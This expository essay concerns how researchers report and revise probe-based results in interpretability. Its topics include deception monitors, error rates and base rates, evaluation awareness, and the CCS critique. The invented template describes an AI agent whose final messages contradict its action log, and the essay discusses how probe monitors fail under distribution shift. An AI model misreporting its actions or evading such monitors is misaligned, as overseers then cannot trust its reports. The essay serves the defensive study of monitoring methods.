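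## What should a report of a probe result state?

Researchers have no agreed standard for reporting probe results. Barez and colleagues say that standards in interpretability research are still evolving, and three proposals from 2026 differ considerably on what researchers should disclose.

### Three proposals

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies:

1. Report baselines from control tasks.
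2. Use the simplest probe possible, unless there is a good reason for a more complex one.
3. Test causal relevance, for example by removing the property from the activations.
4. Report the trend across layers as well as the best score.
5. Distinguish decodability from causal use.
6. Report how stable the results are across random seeds and data splits.

The seven-entry checklist by Joshi and colleagues focuses on how claims are worded. The researcher states what was measured, which rung of the causal ladder the method reaches and which rung the claim needs. If the claim needs a higher rung, the researcher has to run a stronger experiment or word the claim more weakly. The remaining entries cover the explanations not ruled out, the conditions varied to test robustness, and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

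*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes reporting rules only for papers that use causal language. The abstract would state whether the claim is causal and, if so, what kind of argument supports it. A numbered section in the main text would list the identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to settle a causal claim. Researchers would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or name a finding that would count against it. They would also discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed. Lin and Liu model the proposal on econometrics, where anyone who claims a causal effect has to state such assumptions.

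| What the researcher would report | Six standards | Causal checklist | Disclosure of assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a control task | Yes | No | No |
| Scores at layers other than the best | Yes | No | No |
| Stability over seeds | Yes | Suggested | No |
| Test of causal use | Yes | If the claim is causal | If the claim is causal |
| Explanations not ruled out | No | Yes | Partly |
| Models and inputs covered by the claim | No | Yes | No |
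| Results under named distribution shifts | No | Left to the researcher | No |
| Threshold, error rates and base rate | No | No | No |

None of the three proposals requires a paper that presents a deception monitor to report the monitor's false positive rate. The proposals come from debates about how models work, where thresholds rarely matter.

The third of the six standards is too strict if read literally, because it would require a causal test from every probing study, including those that make only predictive claims. Yet Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent detector without causal evidence. They also count early detection and triage among the appropriate uses of probes, but consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's safety from probe results. These positions are compatible if an alarm leads to a further check and nobody treats the absence of alarms as proof of safety.

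### An audit of ten papers

To show that the problem is common, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. Two of the papers were about probing. Eight of the ten abstracts implied a causal claim, and the other two stated one without naming the argument behind it.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
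| Does the paper state its identification assumptions in a dedicated section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could falsify the claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it separate validation results from identification assumptions? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A drop in performance after researchers disable part of a network does not by itself show that the network normally uses that part to perform the task.

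In one of the two probing papers, Huang and colleagues (2023) disabled single neurons in GPT-2 XL. This assumes that single neurons are the right unit to test, but if the model spreads a concept over many neurons, disabling one may change nothing even though the model uses the concept. Lin and Liu found no statement of this assumption in the paper. In the other, Canby and colleagues (2024) discussed the tension between removing a property completely and leaving everything else intact, but they did not list their assumptions either.

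The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Their first question also measures how closely a paper fits their own proposal, since a paper that discussed its assumptions outside a dedicated section could only count as "partly".

A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text contained one. They counted 19 or 26 papers that used validation results as causal support, depending on how they resolved their disagreements. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and say their case rests on logic, not on how common the omission is. The logical argument is stronger, because a causal claim depends on its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

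### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge interpretability by more general scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could in principle prove it wrong, reproducible if researchers find the same thing across runs and under small changes, and predictive if it implies what should happen under stated conditions. They rate probing "yes" on reproducibility and "maybe" on falsifiability and predictability, but give no argument for these ratings.

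The "yes" is too generous because their own definition includes robustness to perturbations. Rerunning the same probe on the same prompts usually gives nearly the same score, as Khatri found, but Noël reversed the sign of a trend by changing the prompts that defined the property.

These standards would be more useful if applied to individual claims rather than whole methods. "The model has a concept of deception" is hard to falsify until the researcher says what evidence would count against it. "This probe will have an AUROC of at least 0.9 on new transcripts from this source" is easy to falsify, and is also a prediction if the researcher writes it down before collecting the transcripts.

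### What other sciences ask for

Researchers outside interpretability have worked on similar problems for longer. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from fields including computer science, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on it. The first item is the population or distribution that the claim is about. Other items cover why the data represent that population, where the data were sampled from, how often each outcome occurs, and any excluded examples.

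Probing papers often name a dataset without naming the population it represents. For example, a claim about "deception" may rest on role-play prompts, with no argument that they resemble the deception an operator would want to catch. Kapoor and colleagues explain that checklists for research on machine-learning methods leave out the population because such research often aims to improve performance on a benchmark. They say their own checklist is not meant for that kind of research, though parts of it could still be useful there.

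They also exclude commercial prediction, partly because its predictions are often easy to check. A company that predicts clicks on its website soon learns whether users clicked. The operator of a deception monitor may never learn which deceptions the monitor missed, so this reason for skipping a checklist does not apply to monitors.

The closest model for reporting a monitor comes from medicine. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items for studies of models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a condition. They developed the list from literature reviews and a survey of experts, starting with 65 candidate items. They distinguish three aspects of performance:

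- **Discrimination** is how well the model separates people with the condition from those without it. The AUROC measures this.
- **Calibration** is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 20%, about 20% have the condition.
- **Clinical utility** is whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm.

Many probe papers report only discrimination, but calibration also matters when someone reads a probe's output as a probability. Probes are often trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so their probabilities can be far too high when positives are rare. Suppose such a probe gives a message an 80% probability of being deceptive, which is odds of 4 to 1, but only one message in 500 is deceptive where the probe is used. If the probe was perfectly calibrated on the balanced data and nothing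 else has changed, the odds fall by a factor of 499 to about 0.008, a probability of about 0.8%.

Collins and colleagues also say that evaluation data should represent the people the model will be used on. They avoid calling a model "validated" because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and it makes sense to avoid the word for probes too.

### Disclosures that researchers already make

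Several recent papers show that the technical details take little space. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives the exact public release of each model, the layers and token from which activations were read, and the numerical format. It states that the models had no additional fine-tuning. It also reports that extracting the activations again on different hardware would reproduce each AUROC only to within about 0.02, so a difference of 0.01 between two tables produced on different machines means little.

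*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training. It requires a control with random labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier the researchers can build from superficial differences between the two sets of questions. A probe could pass the first check and fail the second, because random labels break the link between the label and any confound.

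How researchers judge a control also matters. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) trained probes to detect an intervention in a model's activations, then retrained them on shuffled labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting margins centred on −0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.073. An automatic check failed a probe if any of these margins exceeded 0.1 in absolute value. If the margins follow a normal distribution, about 17% of them will exceed that limit by chance, and with 20 shuffles at least one will do so 98% of the time. A sound probe is therefore more likely to fail the check as the number of shuffles increases. The paper recommends comparing the real margin with a high percentile of the shuffled ones instead, and both of its probes pass that test comfortably.

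Comparisons with other methods need similar care. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, a probe located injected vectors with 83.1% accuracy at one fixed injection setting, while the model's own answers were right 37.7% of the time. The model's accuracy rose to 89.6% when the researchers chose the setting to suit its answers. Reporting only the first comparison would have suggested that the model is generally unable to locate the vectors. The paper also gives the shuffled-label score at the fixed setting (12.0%) and separate probe scores for vectors that represent a concept (86.1%) and random vectors (80.2%).

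### A reporting template

The template below combines these proposals with the error rates and shift tests they leave out. The probe, the model and all the numbers are invented. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Property and labels | An AI agent's final message contradicts the log of its actions. Two people labelled each message and agreed on 94%. The researchers excluded the rest. |
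| Model version | Example-8B, version 2.1, in a 16-bit format, with no further fine-tuning. |
| Probe and layer | Logistic regression on the average activation over the message, at layer 18 of 32. Cross-validation on the training data selected the layer. At layers 12 to 24, the test AUROC was 0.93 to 0.96. |
| Data sources | 2,000 training messages from simulated email and shopping tasks, and 1,000 test messages from other tasks of the same kind. Half of each set is false. |
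| In-distribution result | AUROC 0.96 (0.95 to 0.97). |
| Controls | With shuffled labels, 95% of 200 repetitions had an AUROC below 0.53. A classifier that counts words reached 0.81. |
| Shifts tested | AUROC 0.91 on payment apps, 0.88 in Spanish, and 0.74 on runs longer than 100,000 tokens. |
| Worst result | On the long runs, the probe detected 12 of 60 false messages, or 20% (12% to 32%), at the threshold below. |
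| Threshold and error rates | Threshold 3.1, chosen on separate data. In a pilot, the probe flagged 110 of 10,000 honest messages, or 1.1% (0.9% to 1.3%), and missed 60 of 200 false messages from staged failures, or 30% (24% to 37%). |
| Base rate | A manual review found 10 false messages in a random 5,000, or 0.2% (0.1% to 0.4%). At that rate, about 11% of alarms are correct. |
| Other uncertainty | Over five random samples of training data, the test AUROC was 0.95 to 0.96. The confidence intervals do not include this variation. |
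| Causal tests | None. |
| Claims not made | That the model intends to deceive or uses this information, or that the probe detects other lies, works on other versions of the model or withstands attempts to evade it. |

This table lets a reader draw conclusions that the AUROC of 0.96 alone would not support. The researchers excluded the messages on which the labellers disagreed, which are probably the hardest, so the probe may score lower on messages in general. The word-count classifier scored 0.81, so wording predicts the label fairly well. The probe does better, but part of its score may still come from wording.

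The figures imply that in 100,000 messages, the monitor would catch about 140 of 200 false ones and raise about 1,098 false alarms. It is worth running only if catching one false message justifies handling about eight false alarms, before counting the cost of the monitor itself. The base rate is the least certain figure because it rests on only ten cases. Across its confidence interval alone, the share of correct alarms ranges from roughly 6% to 19%.

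A report should give the sample size and the number of shifts tested alongside the worst result, because picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes a probe look worse than it is. If a probe's true detection rate were 70% under each of ten shifts, and the researcher measured each rate on 60 examples, the lowest of the ten would average about 61%. Reporting the best layer's score makes a probe look better than it is for the same reason.

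The report should also give the model's version number, because the result may not hold for other versions. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one stage of a model's training gets worse when applied at another, and Duan found the same after fine-tuning. If the researcher built the probe from contrasting framings, the property entry should include the prompts that defined the property.

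### "We found the model's deception detector"

A researcher who writes about "the model's deception detector" makes several claims at once. "Deception" implies that the labels are right, and "detector" suggests a monitor that works in practice. "The model's" implies that the model has and uses such a mechanism, and that it has only one.

Joshi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the last point. Probes trained on different datasets may find different directions, each capturing part of a larger pattern. A direction's name also depends on the examples the researcher contrasted. If the honest examples were more formal than the dishonest ones, "formality" would describe the direction just as well as "honesty".

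The next table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence would support for the invented probe. Two rows assume further experiments, namely a crossed test set and an intervention.

| Evidence | Strongest permitted sentence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | "A linear probe separates our 2,000 training messages by label." | An error in the data or the code |
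| In-distribution test | "From layer 18, a linear probe can predict whether a message from these simulated tasks contradicts the log." | Scores near chance on new messages from the same tasks |
| Crossed test set | "The probe still predicts the label when length, topic and format do not." | Failure on messages where one of these features points to the wrong label |
| Named shifts | "The AUROC was 0.91 on payment apps and 0.88 in Spanish, but 0.74 on long runs." | Clearly lower scores on new messages of these kinds |
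| Fixed threshold in a pilot | "The probe detected 70% of staged false messages and flagged 1.1% of honest ones." | Clearly different error rates in a repeat of the pilot |
| Intervention | "On these tasks, changing the activation along the probe's direction changes how often the model's message contradicts the log." | Equally large effects from random directions |

All six together would support something like "We trained a probe that detects when this model's reports contradict its action log, and the model's reports depend on the direction the probe reads", followed by the error rates and the shifts tested. They would not support the original sentence. The researchers would also have to show that the model itself computes whether a report is false and uses the answer before calling this the model's own detector, and rule out other mechanisms before calling it the only one.

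A report should state that a linear probe can decode a property rather than that the model "encodes" it. Barez and colleagues accept "P is encoded" as a claim that a probe can establish, but many readers take "encodes" to mean that the model uses the property.

Negative results need equally careful wording. *Excess Separability* explains that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen place. That result is not enough to conclude that "the model has no representation of deception", which is a much broader claim.

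### Why causal use and monitoring are separate claims

To test causal use, a researcher can transfer the part of the activation that the probe reads from one input to another. Barez and colleagues describe this version of activation patching. Let x₁ be the activation on an input with the property, x₂ the activation on an input without it, and w the probe's weights. The researcher replaces x₂ with

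x₂′ = x₂ + ((w·x₁ − w·x₂) / (w·w)) w

This gives the second input the first input's probe score and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. If the model's output then shifts towards the property, the model uses information along that direction. An operator can't tell from this result how often the monitor would raise a false alarm.

A probe can be a perfect monitor even if the information it reads has no effect on the model's output. Suppose one number in the activation is always 1 when a message is false and 0 when it is honest, but no later layer uses that number. A probe that reads the number has an AUROC of 1, but patching the number doesn't change the output.

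A probe can also read information that the model uses and still fail to predict the model's answers. Suppose a model plays Jayabahu's game without mistakes, giving allies the secret bit and rivals its opposite, and half of its users are rivals. If researchers change the bit that the model's later layers read, every answer changes, so the model uses the bit. But a probe that reads only the bit predicts the answer correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing. It also can't show whether the answer is a lie, because that depends on who is asking.

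Real models show a milder form of this separation. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* covers, the layer where a probe reads a property best differs from the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most damage. A researcher who makes claims about both should therefore report the layer for each, and not assume that the best layer for a monitor is also the best place to intervene.

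### Cost, box-ticking and exploratory work

Filling in the template takes time, but many entries need little computing. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports that training its full set of probes, with 1,000 resamplings of the data to estimate uncertainty, takes one to two hours on an ordinary processor. *Refit the Probe* reports that its main recommendation, retraining the probe after a deletion, requires one probe fit.

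Labelled data from real use takes much more work to collect. In the invented example, the manual review of 5,000 messages found only ten false ones. It would be unreasonable to demand such a review from someone who claims only that a property is decodable. But a researcher who recommends a monitor for deployment needs to report an estimate of its error rates or say that the estimate is missing.

A more serious worry is that researchers will fill in checklists without improving their work. Medicine offers some evidence for this. The first version of TRIPOD appeared in 2015, and *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (2021) still concluded that reporting in oncology needed to improve. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found missing key details or overinterpreted results in studies of prediction models. Publishing a checklist is therefore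 not enough, but checklists may still help. Reporting might have been worse without them, and Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that they have improved reporting in other fields.

Lin and Liu accept that a section on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones. Asking for numbers also helps, because a statement like "12 of 60 detected on long runs" gives a specific result that others can check. Without numbers, a researcher could write "We tested robustness" after changing only the random seed.

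Strict rules could also discourage exploratory work, in which researchers try many ideas before they know which are worth testing properly. Barez and colleagues consider probing most productive at this stage, as a source of hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to raise barriers to publication, and argue that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one that goes beyond its evidence. The template is compatible with exploratory work if reviewers accept "not tested" as an answer. If they reject papers for admitting gaps, researchers will have a reason to omit those entries.

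Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and see no need for the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that these researchers need not meet those standards if they describe their results without causal language. This answers the objection, but their proposal doesn't cover every misleading claim, since a claim about a monitor's accuracy can mislead without using causal language.

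### Is success on well-chosen tasks enough?

The pragmatic view goes further and holds that researchers may not need to explain a probe's success at all. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who want researchers to choose tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and to judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, a probe that catches staged deception on realistic tasks with fewer resources than the alternatives is worth using, and what it reads in the activations is a secondary question.

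This view has clear advantages for monitors. It focuses on results that matter to an operator, and it requires comparing probes with simpler methods, such as the confidence scores that beat most probes in the study by Roy and colleagues. It also avoids relying on internal measures of quality that may have little to do with usefulness.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds beyond the task. Two probes can do equally well for different reasons, and only one of them may work in deployment. They cite probes that failed under distribution shift. These probes were built on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They think researchers should establish which explanations the evidence rules out, so that they know in advance which assumption to check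 and what failure to expect if it is wrong.

The reply is right that a good score on one task does not distinguish these explanations, but that doesn't mean a monitor needs causal evidence. A pragmatist can add tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct, such as a crossed test set to separate format from purpose. The theoretical guarantees that Joshi and colleagues favour also rest on assumptions, for instance that the relevant concepts vary separately in the data. They acknowledge that whether such assumptions hold in deployment is an open practical question.

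Neither approach can guarantee good performance on unforeseen inputs. Pragmatists may reasonably leave the template's causal entry empty, but they have more reason than anyone to fill in the entries on data sources, shifts and the worst result, because their whole argument depends on how closely the chosen tasks resemble the intended use.

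## How should the claim change after later criticism?

A probe result usually supports several claims, and a valid criticism rarely affects all of them. If a critic shows that a deception probe detects formality instead, researchers can no longer say that it tracks deception, but they should keep the finding that the two sets of activations are separable, which is still true. Pointing out that nobody has disputed the probe's accuracy doesn't answer the criticism, which is about what the probe detects.

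### Matching criticisms to claims

| Criticism | What it undermines | What it leaves standing | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a confound | The probe tracks the named property | The probe separates these two sets | Rename what the probe detects, or retrain it on crossed data |
| The labels are wrong | Every claim about the named property | The probe separates the sets as labelled | Relabel the data and score the probe again |
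| The probe fails on a new kind of input | Claims that cover such inputs | Results on the inputs already tested | Report the failure and narrow the scope |
| The target has become rarer in use | The share of alarms that are correct | Both error rates at the old threshold | Recalculate the share and choose a new threshold |
| The developer has updated the model | Use of the old figures for the new version | The figures for the old version | Measure again before relying on the probe |
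| Another team cannot replicate the result | Unclear until someone finds the cause | Unclear until someone finds the cause | Disclose the full procedure |

When a probe fails on a new kind of input, narrowing the claim's scope is sometimes not enough. An AUROC far below 0.5 on the new inputs, like the one Kumar found on MASK with a probe for instructed lies, is also evidence of a confound, and it casts doubt on what the probe detected in the original test.

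A lower base rate does not change the error rates as long as the harmful and harmless inputs stay the same. For the invented monitor from the reporting template, a drop in the share of false messages from 0.2% to 0.05% would cut the share of alarms that are correct from about 11% to about 3%. To get back to 11% without losing detections, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about a quarter, and a threshold strict enough for that would probably miss more false messages.

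Failed replications are the hardest to interpret. Noël reproduced published evaluation-awareness scores to within 0.002 on three of four models, but only after matching three settings that the original description left out, including the encoding of line breaks. A researcher who guessed differently might have reported a failed replication. The original team should therefore first publish the whole procedure. If the result appears only under that procedure, it isn't wrong, but the claim has to mention the procedure.

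### Finding what a model knows, without labels

The best-documented case of a probing claim that shrank under criticism began with a practical problem. Probes need labels, and people can't supply correct labels for questions that a model can answer and they can't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search (CCS):

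1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Choose the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

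[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, giving it a loss of 0.25. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher test accuracy.

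Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. A sixth model, T0, was 90.5% accurate when asked directly and 77.6% with CCS. Burns and colleagues left it out of the average because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. The exclusion is reasonable, but including T0 would have reduced the advantage of CCS over asking directly from 4 points to 1.2.

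Besides reporting accuracy, Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy, so a probe with a low loss would tend to find what the model represents as true, even when its output differs. To support this, they began the prompt with a prefix of questions and wrong answers. The prefix lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noted that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix with wrong answers may have lowered accuracy just by being unfamiliar.

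### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked the argument about consistency with a short proof. Take any yes-no feature h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This probe has a perfect loss, but its output carries no information about cats. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could compute it. Since p⁺ and p⁻ must be opposite, a linear probe needs a feature in the activations that reverses when the answer changes. Whether the answer agrees with a named person is such a feature, but the presence of a name in the question is not, because it is the same for both answers.

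Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. So did two standard methods that don't use consistency, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. When the prompts ended in a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", the accuracy of all three methods on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly.

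In a subtler version, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion of the text being tested. Instead, earlier examples showed her always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new company texts, almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers and the rest gave the correct topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The two other methods mostly stayed correct.

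Much of the original result survived. With ordinary prompts, the methods still classified the reviews accurately, as Burns and colleagues had reported. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the inserted opinions hadn't removed the correct answer from the activations. The pairs of texts also remained useful. Burns and colleagues had found that the main direction of difference within the pairs gives 70.1% accuracy without using a consistency loss. The later criticism undermined the inference from a low loss to knowledge. An accurate claim would be that CCS finds a prominent feature that reverses with the answer, and that on these datasets this feature often matched the truth.

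The critics suggest that the probe represents Alice's opinion, but they acknowledge that it may only detect whether the prompt repeats the word "positive" or "negative" or contains one of each. Under either explanation, the probe wasn't reading the model's view of the review, but only the first explanation supports claims about simulated characters.

Later researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the pairs by their most prominent features and subtracts the averages within each group. In the Banana example, "positive" texts that end in "Banana" would have one average and those that end in "Shed" would have another. Subtracting these averages would remove the combination of word and answer that misled the probe. The repair depends on whether the clustering finds the right groups.

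*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS probes, trained on nine datasets with 30 random starts each, did not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. Unlike the problem shown by the proof, which no training method can fix, this one concerns whether training succeeds, so a better training method could fix it.

The problem also affects methods other than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a newer method, which searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another, and reports that it can match or exceed human supervision. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method that needs less compute, along with CCS and probes trained on easier, labelled questions. One dataset consisted of political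 statements, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Most methods found the leaning even when prompted for accuracy. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, which also included training sets with few false examples and questions without a definite answer. Training a probe on labels from an easier task therefore doesn't guarantee that it finds the intended feature.

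### Reanalysing two studies of evaluation awareness

Besides the experiment with 36 framings, Noël rechecked two published studies of whether a model's size affects how well probes detect tests. One claim held up, and the data were insufficient to decide the other.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the score rises with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.600. They used each model's best layer, which inflates the score. Noël estimated how much of each score the search over layers would produce by itself and subtracted it. This amount was 30% of the reported score for the median model. Because it hardly grew with model size (a correlation of 0.146), subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only slightly, to 0.561.

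With 15 models, a correlation of 0.561 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.83, even if we treat related models as independent. The correction is tiny compared with this uncertainty. Noël's conclusion that the claim "survives" accounts only for the search over layers. Noël did not compare the result with content-free directions, which would require the study's contrast prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The trend reversed when the framing changed in Noël's own experiment, so the revised claim should name the prompts used.

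Manek (2026) reported that the depth of the best layer shifts with size across 11 models. But probe scores are often nearly the same at many layers. If the AUROC is 0.80 at layer 8, 0.81 at layer 14 and 0.80 at layer 22, a slightly different set of test prompts could move the peak by many layers. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. The depth may shift with size, but a single best layer per model is too imprecise to show it. Noël recommends reporting how often each layer came out best.

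Noël was similarly cautious about a possible criticism of Chaudhary and colleagues, who had dropped the Qwen models from their main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high. They cited reports that those models had seen benchmark questions in training. Contamination should raise the score under any framing, but in Noël's experiment the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under exactly 18 of the 36 framings. This result shows that the pattern alone isn't enough to identify its cause, but it doesn't rule out contamination.

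These checks were possible only because the two groups released their data. In two of the released files, the axes for layers and prompts are swapped relative to the others. This may be an error, and the sign of a published trend depends on which order is right. Noël reported the discrepancy to the researchers without deciding which order was correct. Others can't check a study this way if its data isn't released, so a lack of published criticism is weak evidence that a result is sound.

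### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a logistic regression, like many probes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and it was in wide use before outsiders had checked it. An external validation published in 2021 found an AUROC of 0.63. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, which summarises that study, notes that the accuracy was lower than previously reported. A result from one hospital was not enough to establish the model's accuracy elsewhere, since the AUROC in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

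Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, include a confound among the likely reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore have come from the judgment of the staff it was supposed to warn.

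Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own patients, and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found a somewhat wider range. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that detects 60% of cases | Visits with sepsis | Alarms that are correct |
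|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or raise far too many alarms. The table also leaves out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that began within the first hour before a blood count was available, so it doesn't show how well the model works for those patients.

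The criticism led to a better model, but Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second.

### A proposal for continuous review

Criticism of interpretability papers often appears in forum posts, social media threads and private messages, where later readers may never find it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a public platform to collect this criticism and complement peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and comments on single plots at any time, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines.

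The platform would grade claims rather than papers. A user links a claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on, and may mark each link as weak or strong. Researchers or language models then assign each statement a validity score. If a statement's score changes, the platform updates the claims that depend on that statement and alerts the people who follow those claims. Lan and colleagues describe the scores as suggestions and leave the final judgement to people.

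They suggest calculating the scores with probabilistic soft logic, in which every statement has a value between 0 and 1, and "A and B" has the value max(0, a + b − 1). Suppose the claim that a probe tracks deception depends on the labels being correct, rated 0.9, and on the absence of a confound, rated 0.8. The claim then gets a support score of 0.7. If a critic demonstrates a confound and the second rating falls to 0.2, the support score falls to 0.1. The claim that the probe separates the two sets depends on neither statement, so its score stays the same. The links would automate the updates made by hand in the table at the start of this section.

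One difficulty is that the ratings are opinions, so a calculated 0.7 may look more objective than it is. Another is that Lan and colleagues want the system to mark a claim as very dubious once an assumption behind it fails, which would be a mistake if other evidence independently supports the claim.

They also describe an invented audit of a study that claims to have found the components a model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main plots, but notice that the study measures only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose an intervention raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.30 and the probability of "not urgent" from 0.30 to 0.45. Both probabilities rise by half, so the model's relative preference between the two answers hasn't changed, even though the first increase looks like success on its own. The auditors reject the causal conclusion and keep the rest of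 the design. Probe claims need the same kind of selective revision.

The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust such an audit system until researchers have tested it in practice. A research team can still use the central idea without the platform, by keeping an ordinary file that lists what each claim depends on.

### A revision procedure

A team can start with four commitments: to date its claims, publish failures, state in advance when it will withdraw a claim, and let outsiders retest the probe. The invented monitor from the template might accumulate a record like this:

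| Date | What happened | How the claim changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The team publishes results for version 2.1 of the model. | The monitor detects 70% of staged false messages and flags 1.1% of honest ones. |
| 20 May | A user reports misses in Portuguese. A new test detects 9 of 60. | The scope now excludes Portuguese. |
| 1 July | A manual review finds that 0.05% of messages are false, down from 0.2%. | About 3% of alarms are correct, down from 11%. The team looks for a new threshold. |
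| 15 August | The developer fine-tunes the model and releases version 2.2. | All figures apply to version 2.1 only. |
| 2 September | An outside group tests version 2.2 at the old threshold. The monitor detects 104 of 200 false messages, and the AUROC is 0.94. | The team withdraws the monitoring claim for version 2.2. The claim that a probe can decode the property stands. |

The dates matter because a claim without one seems to apply to whatever model is current. Readers also need the old entries. If the team had replaced the March figures with new ones, nobody could see that an update had cut the monitor's detections by a quarter.

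In September the team withdrew its claim because it had promised in March to do so if its monitor detected fewer than 60% of the false messages in a test of 200. The test size is part of the condition because it affects how reliable the result is. With 200 messages, a monitor that still detects 70% would score below 60% about once in a thousand tests, and one that had dropped to 50% would almost always do so. With only 20 messages, the first would fail 11% of the time and the second would pass 25% of the time.

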